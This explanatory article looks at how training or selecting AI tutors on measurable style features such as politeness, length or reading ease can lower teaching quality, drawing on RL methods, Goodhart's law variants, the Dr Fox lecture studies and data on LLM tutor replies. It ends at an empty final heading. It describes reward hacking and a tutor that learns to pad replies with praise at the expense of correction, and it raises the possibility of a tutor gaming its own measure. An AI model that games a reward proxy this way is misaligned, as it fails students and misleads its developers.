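# Goodhart's law in AI tutoring: how optimising measurable style features can lower teaching quality

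## Teaching quality, style features and proxy objectives

An AI tutor is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that teaches a student through conversation. Its developers want it to teach well, but teaching quality, meaning how well a tutor's conduct helps a student learn, is hard to measure. Style features such as politeness, warmth, reading ease and length are easy to measure because they are properties of wording, and a program can score them without checking whether the text teaches anything. Developers who train or choose a tutor by such a score are using it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for their goal. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. A tutor optimised for style can therefore become more courteous or easier to read while teaching no better than before, or worse.

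A pupil might work out 43 − 17 and get 34 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column (7 − 3 = 4 in the ones, 4 − 1 = 3 in the tens). The right answer is 26. A courteous tutor might reply, "Nice work so far. Could you please take another look?" A plainer one might reply, "You took 3 from 7 in the ones column. What do you do when the top digit is the smaller one?" The courteous tutor only hints that something is wrong. The plainer tutor makes two instructional moves, which are things a tutor does to advance learning, by locating the slip and asking for the step the pupil left out.

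The courteous reply gets the higher politeness score. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected ratings of more than 10,000 requests between users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request, and the researchers adjusted the ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.7. They then calculated the average rating of the Wikipedia requests that contained each marker. Requests with deference, such as "Nice work so far", averaged +0.78, those with "please" in mid-sentence +0.49, and those with "could" or "would" +0.47. The plain reply contains markers with negative averages. Requests with a sentence starting with "you" averaged −0.30, and direct questions −0.27. A request can contain several markers, so the averages overlap and should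 not be added up, but they all indicate a higher score for the courteous reply.

Those raters judged requests as if a co-worker had emailed them, but a direct question that seems curt from a colleague is ordinary from a teacher. A classifier that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained on Wikipedia was also less accurate on another site. It sorted polite from impolite requests with 84% accuracy on Wikipedia but only 68% on Stack Exchange, where human raters reached 81%.

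This does not mean that courtesy itself lowers teaching quality. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) contrasts the reply "That is a good try" with one that praises the student's step-by-step work and adds, "let's take a closer look at that final calculation". Both replies are kind, but only the longer one tells the student where to look, a difference that a politeness score does not measure.

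### Why developers score style

Measuring learning directly takes students, tests and time. The usual measure is the learning gain, the improvement between a test before tutoring and a test after it. *StudentBench* (2026) compared the gains of people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, under AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring. It excluded old GRE questions because language models may have been trained on them. It counted two groups as equivalent if their gains differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 250 students in each group. The study added new AI tutors as they appeared, which illustrates a difficulty for developers, whose models change faster than students can sit tests.

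Even a large trial may measure only short-term learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM in British classrooms, on the mathematics platform Eedi. The researchers randomly assigned the source of tutoring for each session, which is an efficient way to study immediate outcomes. But the same student could have different kinds of tutor on different days, so the trial could not isolate the cumulative effect of working with LearnLM.

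*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes how the team behind Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, uses live metrics for "hill climbing", or improving the product through many small changes. The team ranks primary metrics highest, including whether a student can answer a new item that tests the same skill, and does not accept a decline in them for gains in lower-ranked metrics without analysis. Secondary metrics may slip a little if a primary one improves. The team uses guardrail metrics, such as the share of conversations that end in a server error, to decide when to shut an experiment down. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against a rubric, checks the tutor's mathematics. Even in this careful arrangement, the best quick measure of learning is a proxy, because a student who answers the next item correctly may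 not know the method months later.

Style features take far less effort to measure than teaching quality. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun computed several for 2,444 replies to student errors in mathematics. Length is the number of word pieces on a logarithmic scale. The reading-ease score depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Politeness is the probability that a trained classifier gives to the label "polite". A computer can calculate each of these in milliseconds for every draft a model writes. Human annotators had to rate the teaching in the same replies, judging whether each one identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and told the student what to do next.

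Automatic style scores can measure the style feature inaccurately, and a good style score can go to a reply that teaches poorly. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun hand-labelled the fifty replies to which their politeness classifier had given the most extreme scores. The classifier scored a reply they considered polite above one they did not about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among their examples of human replies with the highest reading-ease scores is "Ah, not quite. 100 * 2 = 200". This is very easy to read, but it is an answer handover, because the tutor gives the solution and leaves the student nothing to do.

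### How a score shapes a model

A score affects a tutor only when someone uses it to make choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after their initial training on large amounts of text, describes the main ways to do this. They differ in how much they can change the tutor.

The simplest way to optimise for a score is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N replies to the same student message, the program scores them all, and the student sees only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so the student only receives replies it could have written without the scoring. For example, if the score measures politeness and the drafts are a courteous reply and a plain reply to 43 − 17, the student gets the courteous one.

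Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, builds the preference into the model. In rejection sampling, one form of fine-tuning, the model writes several replies to each of many prompts (typically 10 to 30 or more per prompt, according to Lambert), a scoring model ranks them, and the developer trains the original model to imitate the top ones. The courteous reply becomes a training example, so the next time a pupil makes a borrowing error in subtraction, the tutor is more likely to open with praise and a vague request, even when no scoring model selects among its replies.

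In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted slightly towards outputs that score higher. This repeats many thousands of times, and because each round builds on the last, the model can end up producing replies that its original version would almost never have produced. Lambert calls reinforcement learning a very strong optimizer that tends to extract whatever reward is available. If the model can get a high reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal the reward was meant to express, it is likely to learn that behaviour. This is called reward hacking.

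To limit the drift, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one takes replies written by the trained model, divides each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If training has made an opening phrase eight times as likely, that phrase adds ln 8, or about 2.1, to the logarithm for a reply that begins with it. The setting β determines the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the tutor closer to its original behaviour and limits how far it can change to increase its reward. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use such a penalty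 as of 2026. Because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, and not whether a change helps a pupil, it slows useful and harmful drift alike.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation behind it. The version most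 people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

As a slogan, the law does not explain why the relationship collapses, and the reason affects what a developer should do about it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

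*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is imperfect, because selecting for a high score selects both for the goal and for whatever else affects the score. A developer who keeps the most polite of twenty drafts gets one that is certainly more polite than it needed to be and, if politeness and teaching quality are correlated at all, probably somewhat better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four types. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that ordinary statistics can deal with it, because a developer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the score accordingly.

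*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a tutor well outside the range of replies on which the proxy was checked. Shorter sentences may well go with clearer ones in the explanations people ordinarily write, but optimisation can produce replies of three or four words that contain no explanation. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. The relationship may always have been more complicated than the simple rule fitted to it, with an error too small to notice in ordinary cases. Or the relationship may be different in the extreme region, as when a reply becomes so short that it turns from a hint into an answer. Developers get little warning in either case, because the proxy worked well on every reply they looked at beforehand.

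In the *causal* variant, optimisation adds a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that applies to tutoring almost unchanged. Suppose informative answers tend to be both better and longer. Pushing for length then makes answers longer but no better. A tutor that has understood why a pupil wrote 34 has more to explain, so its replies may be longer, but a tutor told to write more will pad. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal only because of the instruction, since someone who merely picks the longer of two existing replies may still get some of the understanding that made it long. In their school example, a teacher alters the grades, which changes the measure without changing what pupils have learned.

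Even a well-established correlation between a style feature and good teaching is weak grounds for training on the feature, because the correlation comes from replies that nobody had yet optimised for that feature.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If a school district announces that it will buy whichever tutor scores highest for politeness, a company with a poor tutor can add "please" and a compliment to every message, and the ranking then mostly reflects which companies were willing to do that. The second party may also be the tutor itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this case in 2022 because its models were too weak to actively manipulate a measure, but it warned that later models might be able to. Four years later, *StudentBench* never let its AI tutors see the post-test and told them in their prompts not to speculate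 about its contents. A tutor that knew the questions could have raised scores by drilling students on the answers.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how a proxy can merely waste effort under light pressure and do damage under heavy pressure.

Suppose a developer ranks draft replies by a proxy P = Q + S, where Q is teaching quality and S is style. Both vary from draft to draft along a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0, independently of each other. Quality has variance 1 and style has variance 4, so the proxy has variance 5 and quality accounts for a fifth of it. For normal variables, the expected quality of a draft with proxy score p is

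p × (variance of Q) ÷ (variance of P) = p ÷ 5.

A draft that scores 5 points above average on the proxy is therefore expected to be only 1 point above average in quality, with the other 4 points coming from style.

The best of fifty drafts would score about 5. If the developer could rank the same fifty by quality itself, the winner would be about 2.25 points above average in quality, so selecting by the proxy gives less than half of the possible improvement. About 13% of all drafts that score 5 are worse teaching than the average draft. The pupil still benefits on average, and stricter selection would help more, with the same small gain in quality for each extra point of score. Both of these benefits depend on the bell curves. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the non-quality part of the score has a heavy enough tail, quality can fall as the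 proxy rises among the top scorers.

It also depends on style taking no words away from the rest of the reply. Suppose the tutor now has 100 words per reply, and before training it uses 10 for encouragement and 90 to address the pupil's error. The new proxy gives one point for each encouraging word and none for any other word. The tutor can reach the maximum score of 100 only by using every word for encouragement, which leaves the pupil who wrote 34 with no help on the ones column.

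How close training comes to that corner depends on the KL penalty. If each word is a separate choice between encouragement and explanation, the penalised reward is highest when training multiplies the starting odds of an encouraging word, 10 to 90, by e^(1/β).

| Penalty setting β | Encouraging words | Words left for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 23 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
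| 0.2 | 94 | 6 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100 | 0 |

With β at 1, the pupil may lose little, and a discouraged pupil might benefit from the extra kindness. At 0.2, almost none of the explanation is left. The proxy rises at every step down the table, so a developer would have to look at the teaching itself to find where the changes become harmful. Real tutors have no fixed limit of 100 words, so one might keep its full explanation and add the praise to it. But pupils have limited attention and could miss an explanation surrounded by praise.

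Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same behaviour in a simulation. They rewarded a tutor for keeping simulated students engaged, and it learned to choose encouragement too often. Encouragement raised engagement more than any other available action but added nothing to the students' mastery of the material.

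## Expressive lecturers: student ratings and student learning

Colleges relied on proxies for teaching quality long before AI tutors existed. The most common is the student rating, a score that students give their lecturer on a questionnaire near the end of a course. Nearly all North American colleges use these ratings to evaluate their teachers, according to *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017), and the results can affect hiring, pay and promotion. Like politeness in an AI tutor's written reply, a lecturer's gestures, humour and lively voice are easy for anyone to notice and may or may not come with good teaching.

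### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly gave an actor the name Dr Fox and an impressive but fictitious biography, and sent him to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about (described in Armstrong, 1980). He gave the talk three times, to 55 people in all, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. He spoke for an hour and took questions for thirty minutes. The talk consisted of double talk, invented words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. On a questionnaire afterwards, the listeners called it clear, and more than 90% said it had stimulated their thinking. Armstrong reports that none of them realised it was nonsense, although Walker points out that nobody asked them whether they had understood it.

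The study had no control group, so it cannot show how the same people would have rated a dull lecture or a sound one. It also did not test the listeners. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), Ware, who had worked on the original study, and Williams conceded that without a test nobody could know whether the listeners had been under an illusion of learning. People can enjoy a lecture and rate it highly without believing they learned anything from it. A much later replication, *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, concluded that it could rule out "educational seduction", the idea that the actor had fooled his audience into thinking they had learned something significant.

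### Varying delivery and content separately

Ware and Williams supplied the missing comparisons. They filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The versions contained 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with stories, unrelated examples and circular discussion replacing the omitted points. At each level of content, the actor was enthusiastic, funny and friendly in one film and much flatter in the other. Ware and Williams called the lively manner "seduction", and later work mostly calls it expressiveness.

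The researchers randomly split three existing classes into six groups, and each group watched one film. The 207 students with complete data filled in an 18-item rating form and took a 26-question multiple-choice test.

| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
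| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Expressive delivery raised both ratings and test scores. Students who saw the expressive version got about three more questions right when the lecture covered 26 or 14 points, and about one more when it covered 4. In within-group standard deviations, ratings and test scores both rose by roughly 0.6 for the 26-point lecture. Ratings rose more than test scores for the other two, by roughly 1.8 compared with 1.1 for the 14-point lecture and 1.5 compared with 0.4 for the 4-point lecture.

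Ware and Williams were more troubled by the top half of the table. When the actor was expressive, students gave statistically indistinguishable ratings to lectures covering 26, 14 and 4 points, even though their test scores fell as the lectures covered less. When his delivery was flat, they rated the 26-point lecture clearly above the 14-point one.

In their most extreme comparison, students rated an expressive lecture that covered 4 points at least as highly as a flat lecture that covered 26, and both groups averaged 9.5 on the test. Judged by what students could answer afterwards, rather than by how much the lecturer covered, these ratings were about right.

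Across all six lectures, the average ratings and average test scores in the table have a correlation of about 0.87. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) By most standards, that makes ratings a good proxy for learning. But a college that picked the highest-rated lecture would have chosen the expressive one with 14 points over the expressive one with 26, and its students would have got 1.6 fewer questions right. The gap in ratings between those two is too small to mean anything. A proxy can separate good from bad quite well overall and still be nearly useless for choosing among the top candidates, which is the choice that someone optimising for it has to make.

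### Why delivery might raise test scores

Ware and Williams could not tell whether the students who saw the lively films had learned more or had just tried harder on the test. Marsh and Ware, in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, compared students who had different incentives to learn. Without any incentive, expressiveness affected exam performance and every kind of rating more than content did. In the condition most like a real classroom, where students had an incentive to learn, expressiveness affected only the ratings of the instructor's enthusiasm. Those students were judging accurately, since livelier lecturers are more enthusiastic. Content affected their exam results and their ratings of the instructor's knowledge.

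A lively manner seems to work partly by getting people to pay attention, and adds less when they already have a reason to. Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer report results consistent with this in *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements*. In three controlled experiments on online teaching, with 1,465 participants in six samples, expressive body language improved both students' evaluations and their learning. Offering students an incentive for excellent performance, or presenting the teacher as highly prestigious, raised achievement to about the same level as expressive teaching did.

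Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed the Dr Fox experiments in 1982 and found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a small one on achievement, while the reverse was true of content. Ware and Williams's first experiment is therefore unusual in how much expressiveness affected test scores, perhaps because its students had little at stake.

The Dr Fox experiments show that a lecturer's charisma raises student ratings more reliably than it raises learning. The size of the difference depends on who the students are and why they are listening.

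### Fluent delivery and the feeling of learning

A student's sense of having learned is arguably a better proxy than a rating of the lecturer, since it at least refers to learning, but it is easy to shift. In 2013 Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney showed students either a fluent or a halting video of an instructor presenting the same material. In the halting version, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not remember significantly more. In a second experiment, students also got a written script of the video to study. They again rated the fluent instructor higher, and the two groups again learned about the same amount.

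Later experiments have had mixed results on learning. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found the same pattern as in 2013. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that fluency can also affect performance. The effect on students' confidence looks more reliable than any effect on their learning.

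In these experiments, better delivery changed how much students thought they had learned, while their actual learning changed somewhat or not at all. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found a case where perceived and actual learning moved in opposite directions. They studied 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students into two groups for two class meetings, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each group had its own instructor, who taught one topic as a polished lecture and the other as an active class.

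In the lecture, the instructor explained the ideas and solved the example problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. The instructor then gave the same full solution that the lecture group saw. Both classes used identical slides and handouts, so the main difference was whether students had to attempt a problem before seeing the solution.

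At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test. The test's author had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials, and the instructors had not seen the test. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The pattern was similar for both topics. Students also said they would prefer all their physics classes to be taught the way the lecture was.

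A department that chose between these two methods by asking students how much they had learned would have chosen the worse one. The result compares the averages of two teaching methods, so it doesn't mean that the most confident student in a given room had learned the least. Students' sense of how much they had learned matched their test scores more closely among those who already knew more physics. This fits the idea that beginners judge their learning by how smoothly the class went because they have little else to go on.

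Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. In the survey, students who rated the instructor as more effective also reported learning more. The interviewed students took "effective" to mean clear, organised and flowing. Once the researchers controlled for that rating, the type of class, active or passive, no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. However, both answers came from the same short survey, and a student in a good mood could easily have marked both high.

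The tests came straight after class, so they did not measure what students remembered a month later. Two class meetings may also have been too few for students to get used to working harder. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why effort can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved.

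Expert reviewers can make the same mistake as students. Inglis (2019) describes the evaluation of e-proofs, computer presentations that explain mathematical proofs to students. Written comments, numerical ratings and expert peer review were all favourable. But when researchers measured learning, students had learned less while feeling that they had learned more. Inglis attributes this to e-proofs being too easy, because students benefit from having to construct explanations themselves.

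### The dispute over student ratings

These experiments compare a few lectures under controlled conditions. Whether ratings track learning across ordinary courses is a separate question, which researchers have debated for decades. Both sides accept the multisection study as the best design. It uses a large course with many sections, each with its own instructor, in which all the students take the same exam. If students learn more from instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should have higher average exam scores.

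*Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, a 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, pooled studies of 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the overall rating of the instructor and student achievement. At that correlation, a section whose instructor was rated one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.43 standard deviations above average on the exam. For years, colleges and handbooks for new lecturers cited results like this as proof that ratings work.

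Uttl and colleagues re-examined the original studies and found that many were small. Some had only five sections, and a few reported correlations above 0.9, which is implausibly high for two noisy measures. Cohen had given every study equal weight, which matters because small studies need large correlations to reach statistical significance. With five sections, a correlation must be about 0.88 or more to pass the usual threshold, while with 100 sections about 0.2 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those that happened to find a very large correlation.

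They found 97 multisection studies in their own search. The pooled correlation was 0.23, and it fell to 0.12 when they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The three largest studies, with 190, 119 and 85 sections of economics courses, had correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09.

A second problem is that students usually choose their sections. If stronger students sign up for popular instructors, those sections will do well on the exam whoever teaches them. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected correlation between ratings and learning was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues concluded that the two are unrelated.

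That conclusion does not necessarily follow from the data. Before the correction for small studies, the same 34 studies gave a correlation of 0.16, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.32, so someone who distrusts the correction could still believe in a modest link. Removing two extreme outliers raises the uncorrected figure to 0.20 and puts the whole interval above zero. However, the larger studies also suggest a link near zero, even without the correction. Among the adjusted studies with at least 30 sections, the correlation was 0.08, and in the largest tenth it was −0.03, which makes a correlation of 0.43 hard to support.

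Defenders of ratings have mostly argued on broader grounds. *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, from the IDEA Center, which supplies colleges with rating questionnaires, appeals to the large body of earlier research that favours ratings. *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019), also from the IDEA Center, advises readers to check a critical study's design, and how widely its results apply, before accepting press reports of it. This advice is sensible, but it applies equally to the small studies behind the older, more favourable estimates.

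Another defence of student ratings drops the claim that they measure learning. *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, a reply to a later article by Uttl, argues that ratings are valid measures of student satisfaction and that colleges can reasonably use them as such. This position is coherent, and it shifts the disagreement to what colleges should want from their teachers. But it doesn't support using ratings as a proxy for learning, which depends on the claim it drops. More recently, an observational study by Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, reached a sceptical conclusion.

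An exam is also a proxy for teaching quality. A lecturer whose students do no better on the final may have persuaded more of them to take another course in the subject, and a multisection study would not measure that effect.

### When ratings become targets

In all of the lecture experiments, the researchers fixed the teaching before collecting ratings and did not repeatedly revise the lectures to raise those ratings. The experiments with random assignment show that changing a lecturer's manner can change the ratings, but they tested only a few variations in manner, all within the normal range for an actor or teacher.

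Ware and Williams also removed the trade-off that makes optimisation dangerous. They decided in advance how many points each lecture would make, so the actor's jokes could not displace the biochemistry. A lecturer trying to raise a rating is not held to a fixed number of points, and neither is an AI tutor trained on ratings. Students gave the expressive lecture about the same rating whether it made 26 points or 14, so a lecturer could have cut nearly half the content with little change in the ratings.

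Colleges that reward high ratings put teachers under pressure to raise them. *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching* attributes rising grades and shrinking workloads to this pressure, and both make students more satisfied. If that is right, lecturers have found ways to raise their ratings that are unrelated to an expressive manner and may well reduce learning.

The correlation between student ratings and learning may have weakened because of Goodhart's law. Uttl and colleagues note that a 2009 meta-analysis by Clayson found higher correlations in older studies than in newer ones. One would expect this decline if ratings had been informative until colleges began to reward them. But the newer studies also tended to be larger, and larger studies find smaller correlations anyway, so the decline could have appeared even if ratings had never tracked learning well. Separating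 the two explanations would require measuring the same teachers' ratings and their students' learning before and after a college tied pay or promotion to the ratings.

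## Politeness, length and vocabulary in replies to maths errors

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (first posted December 2025, revised May 2026) estimated which features of a tutor's reply to a single maths mistake went with better teaching. The lecture experiments had dealt with whole performances. More polite replies scored slightly worse, and replies with a more varied vocabulary scored better. These are correlations, because nobody trained or selected a tutor on any of the features, but a developer could easily mistake them for advice on what to reward.

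### The replies and their scores

The replies come from a competition to build programs that can judge AI tutors. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*. The organisers took tutoring dialogues from two collections, cut each one off after a student's mistake, and gathered several possible next replies. About three quarters of the dialogues came from MathDial, in which human teachers tutored a language model simulating a student who makes middle-school errors. The rest came from Bridge, in which human tutors worked with real elementary pupils.

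Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used 296 of these dialogues. Each had one reply from an expert tutor and one from each of seven language models: GPT-4, Gemini, Claude Sonnet, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Another 76 replies came from novice tutors, who had answered some of the same dialogues, for a total of 2,444.

Human annotators had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, offered correct and relevant guidance, and made clear what the student should do next ("actionability"). Abdulsalam and Aroyehun gave each of the four answers 2 points for "yes", 1 for "to some extent" and 0 for "no", then added the points into a quality score from 0 to 8.

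The four questions come from *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024). The annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science but did not need teaching experience, on the grounds that they could judge a reply as a student or user would. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The study therefore measures teaching quality by how technically trained readers judged a single reply.

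The score's four questions also leave out whether a reply reveals the final answer, although Maurya and colleagues recorded this. In their data, GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its replies. It still got full marks for identifying the mistake in 94% of its replies and for guidance in 76%. Revealing answers lowered its marks mainly on actionability, where it got full marks in only 46%.

### Measuring the features

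Abdulsalam and Aroyehun measured eight features of each reply, three of which are instructional moves. A tutor presses for reasoning by asking the student to explain a step, as in "Why are you adding 10mph?", and restates by repeating or rewording what the student said. In the study, pressing for accuracy means prompting the student to reconsider whether an answer is right. To detect these moves, the researchers trained a classifier on TalkMoves, a set of classroom transcripts in which human coders had labelled what teachers were doing. From the student's turn and the tutor's reply, the classifier estimates the probability of each move, and the researchers used these probabilities as their measurements.

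The other five are style features. Length, reading ease and politeness are the measures described earlier. Agentic language is a classifier's estimate of how strongly a text expresses intention, control and action. Lexical diversity is the MTLD score, which is higher when a text repeats fewer words.

To calculate MTLD, a program reads through the text and tracks the proportion of distinct words. Whenever that proportion falls to 0.72, the program counts one segment and starts again. The score is the number of words divided by the number of segments. The proportion seldom falls to 0.72 in a short reply, so the standard formula counts the reply as a fraction of a segment. A 20-word reply with one repeated word has a proportion of 0.95, which counts as (1 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.18 of a segment, and gives a score of about 112. If the tutor repeats one more word, the score drops to 56.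 For replies this short, the score depends heavily on whether the tutor uses a word twice.

### Comparing replies to the same mistake

Some mistakes are harder to respond to than others, which could create a misleading correlation between politeness and low scores. If tutors are politer to badly confused students, and those students are also harder to help, polite replies would score lower on average even if politeness had no effect.

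To remove this problem, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun compared each reply only with other replies to the same mistake. They subtracted the average quality score for each dialogue from the score of every reply in it, and did the same with each feature. A reply that scores 7 where the average is 6 counts as +1, and so does one that scores 5 on a harder mistake where the average is 4. They then ran a regression, which estimates how the quality score changes with one feature while the other seven stay the same.

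| Feature | Difference in quality score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | +0.649 | 0.528 to 0.770 |
| Pressing for accuracy | +0.586 | 0.474 to 0.698 |
| Restating | +0.346 | 0.205 to 0.488 |
| Pressing for reasoning | +0.209 | 0.122 to 0.295 |
| Reading ease | +0.082 | −0.029 to 0.192 |
| Length | +0.066 | −0.128 to 0.261 |
| Politeness | −0.160 | −0.265 to −0.055 |
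| Agentic language | −0.693 | −0.790 to −0.596 |

Each number is the difference in points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. For politeness, the difference is 0.16 points on an 8-point scale. A reply loses a full point when an annotator answers one of the four questions with "to some extent" instead of "yes", so politeness matters very little here. Agentic language matters about four times as much. The study found no clear effect of reading ease or length, although the interval for length is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. Together, the eight features account for about 24% of the variation in quality between replies to the same mistake.

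Abdulsalam and Aroyehun also ran the regression for each of the four questions separately. Politeness had a negative coefficient only for actionability. The politer replies were no worse at identifying the mistake, locating it or giving guidance, but they did less to make the next step clear.

### Courtesy and correction

The replies with the lowest and highest politeness scores in the study suggest how this happens. The reply that the classifier rated least polite was "Talk me through why you subtracted 60 from 100?", which asks the student to explain a specific step. The one it rated most polite began "Great job summarizing the main points of the lesson!" and offered to go over any questions. A developer who used best-of-N sampling to pick the politer of these two drafts would choose the second, which teaches nothing because it doesn't mention a mistake or give the student anything specific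 to do.

Most replies are less extreme, and a tutor can be courteous while correcting a student. Of the two kind replies contrasted earlier, "That is a good try" can score almost nothing on the four questions. The other, which adds a suggestion to look more closely at the final calculation, can score points for identifying the mistake, locating it and giving the student something to do, and it loses no points for the praise.

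Human ratings of tone fit this reading. Maurya and colleagues had annotators label each reply as encouraging, neutral or offensive. Novice tutors were encouraging in 90% of their replies, but fewer than 2% of those replies made the next step fully clear. Many were short and generic, such as "this is a good try". Expert tutors were encouraging in only about 12% of their replies and made the next step fully clear in 76%. (The paper's main table gives 92% for the experts' tone, but its separate figures for the two collections, 14% and 11%, combine to about 12%.) Claude Sonnet was encouraging in 55% of its replies, identified the mistake in 85% and made the next step clear in 61%, so encouragement did not stop it from correcting students.

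A short reply has little room for both praise and correction. The example prompt in the study told the model to respond "in a useful and caring way" in one sentence at most. If the model uses that sentence only to show care, it doesn't address the mistake. This instruction may partly explain the small penalty for politeness, which might shrink for tutors that can write a whole paragraph.

### How the models differed from expert tutors

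The experts scored above the average for the mistakes they answered, and the novices scored well below it. The best models came close to the experts, while Phi-3 did about as badly as the novices. The experts' advantage was largest on actionability.

The language models' replies were longer, more polite, more varied in vocabulary and harder to read than the experts'. The models also pressed students less for accuracy and reasoning. In the data of Maurya and colleagues, experts averaged about 85 characters per reply and novices 45, while the models' averages ranged from about 130 to 230. Some models used less agentic language than the experts, and others used close to the same amount.

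It is unclear whether the models restated more or less than the experts. The paper describes restating as more prevalent in the models' replies, but the same sentence reports negative deviations from the experts for every model, which by the paper's convention means less restating. The models probably restated less, since the abstract concludes that they underuse the strategies typical of experts.

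The prompt probably also explains part of this profile. A model told to be caring will tend to sound politer than a teacher given no such instruction, and a model told to fit everything into one sentence will tend to write a long one, which lowers the reply's reading ease.

The seven models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may behave differently, but they also seem to avoid pressing students. The research institute Ai2 built a test, TutorMoments, that replays decision points experienced teachers picked out of real tutoring transcripts. With minimal prompting, language models often gave students more support than they needed and rarely pushed for rigour.

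### Weak points in the evidence

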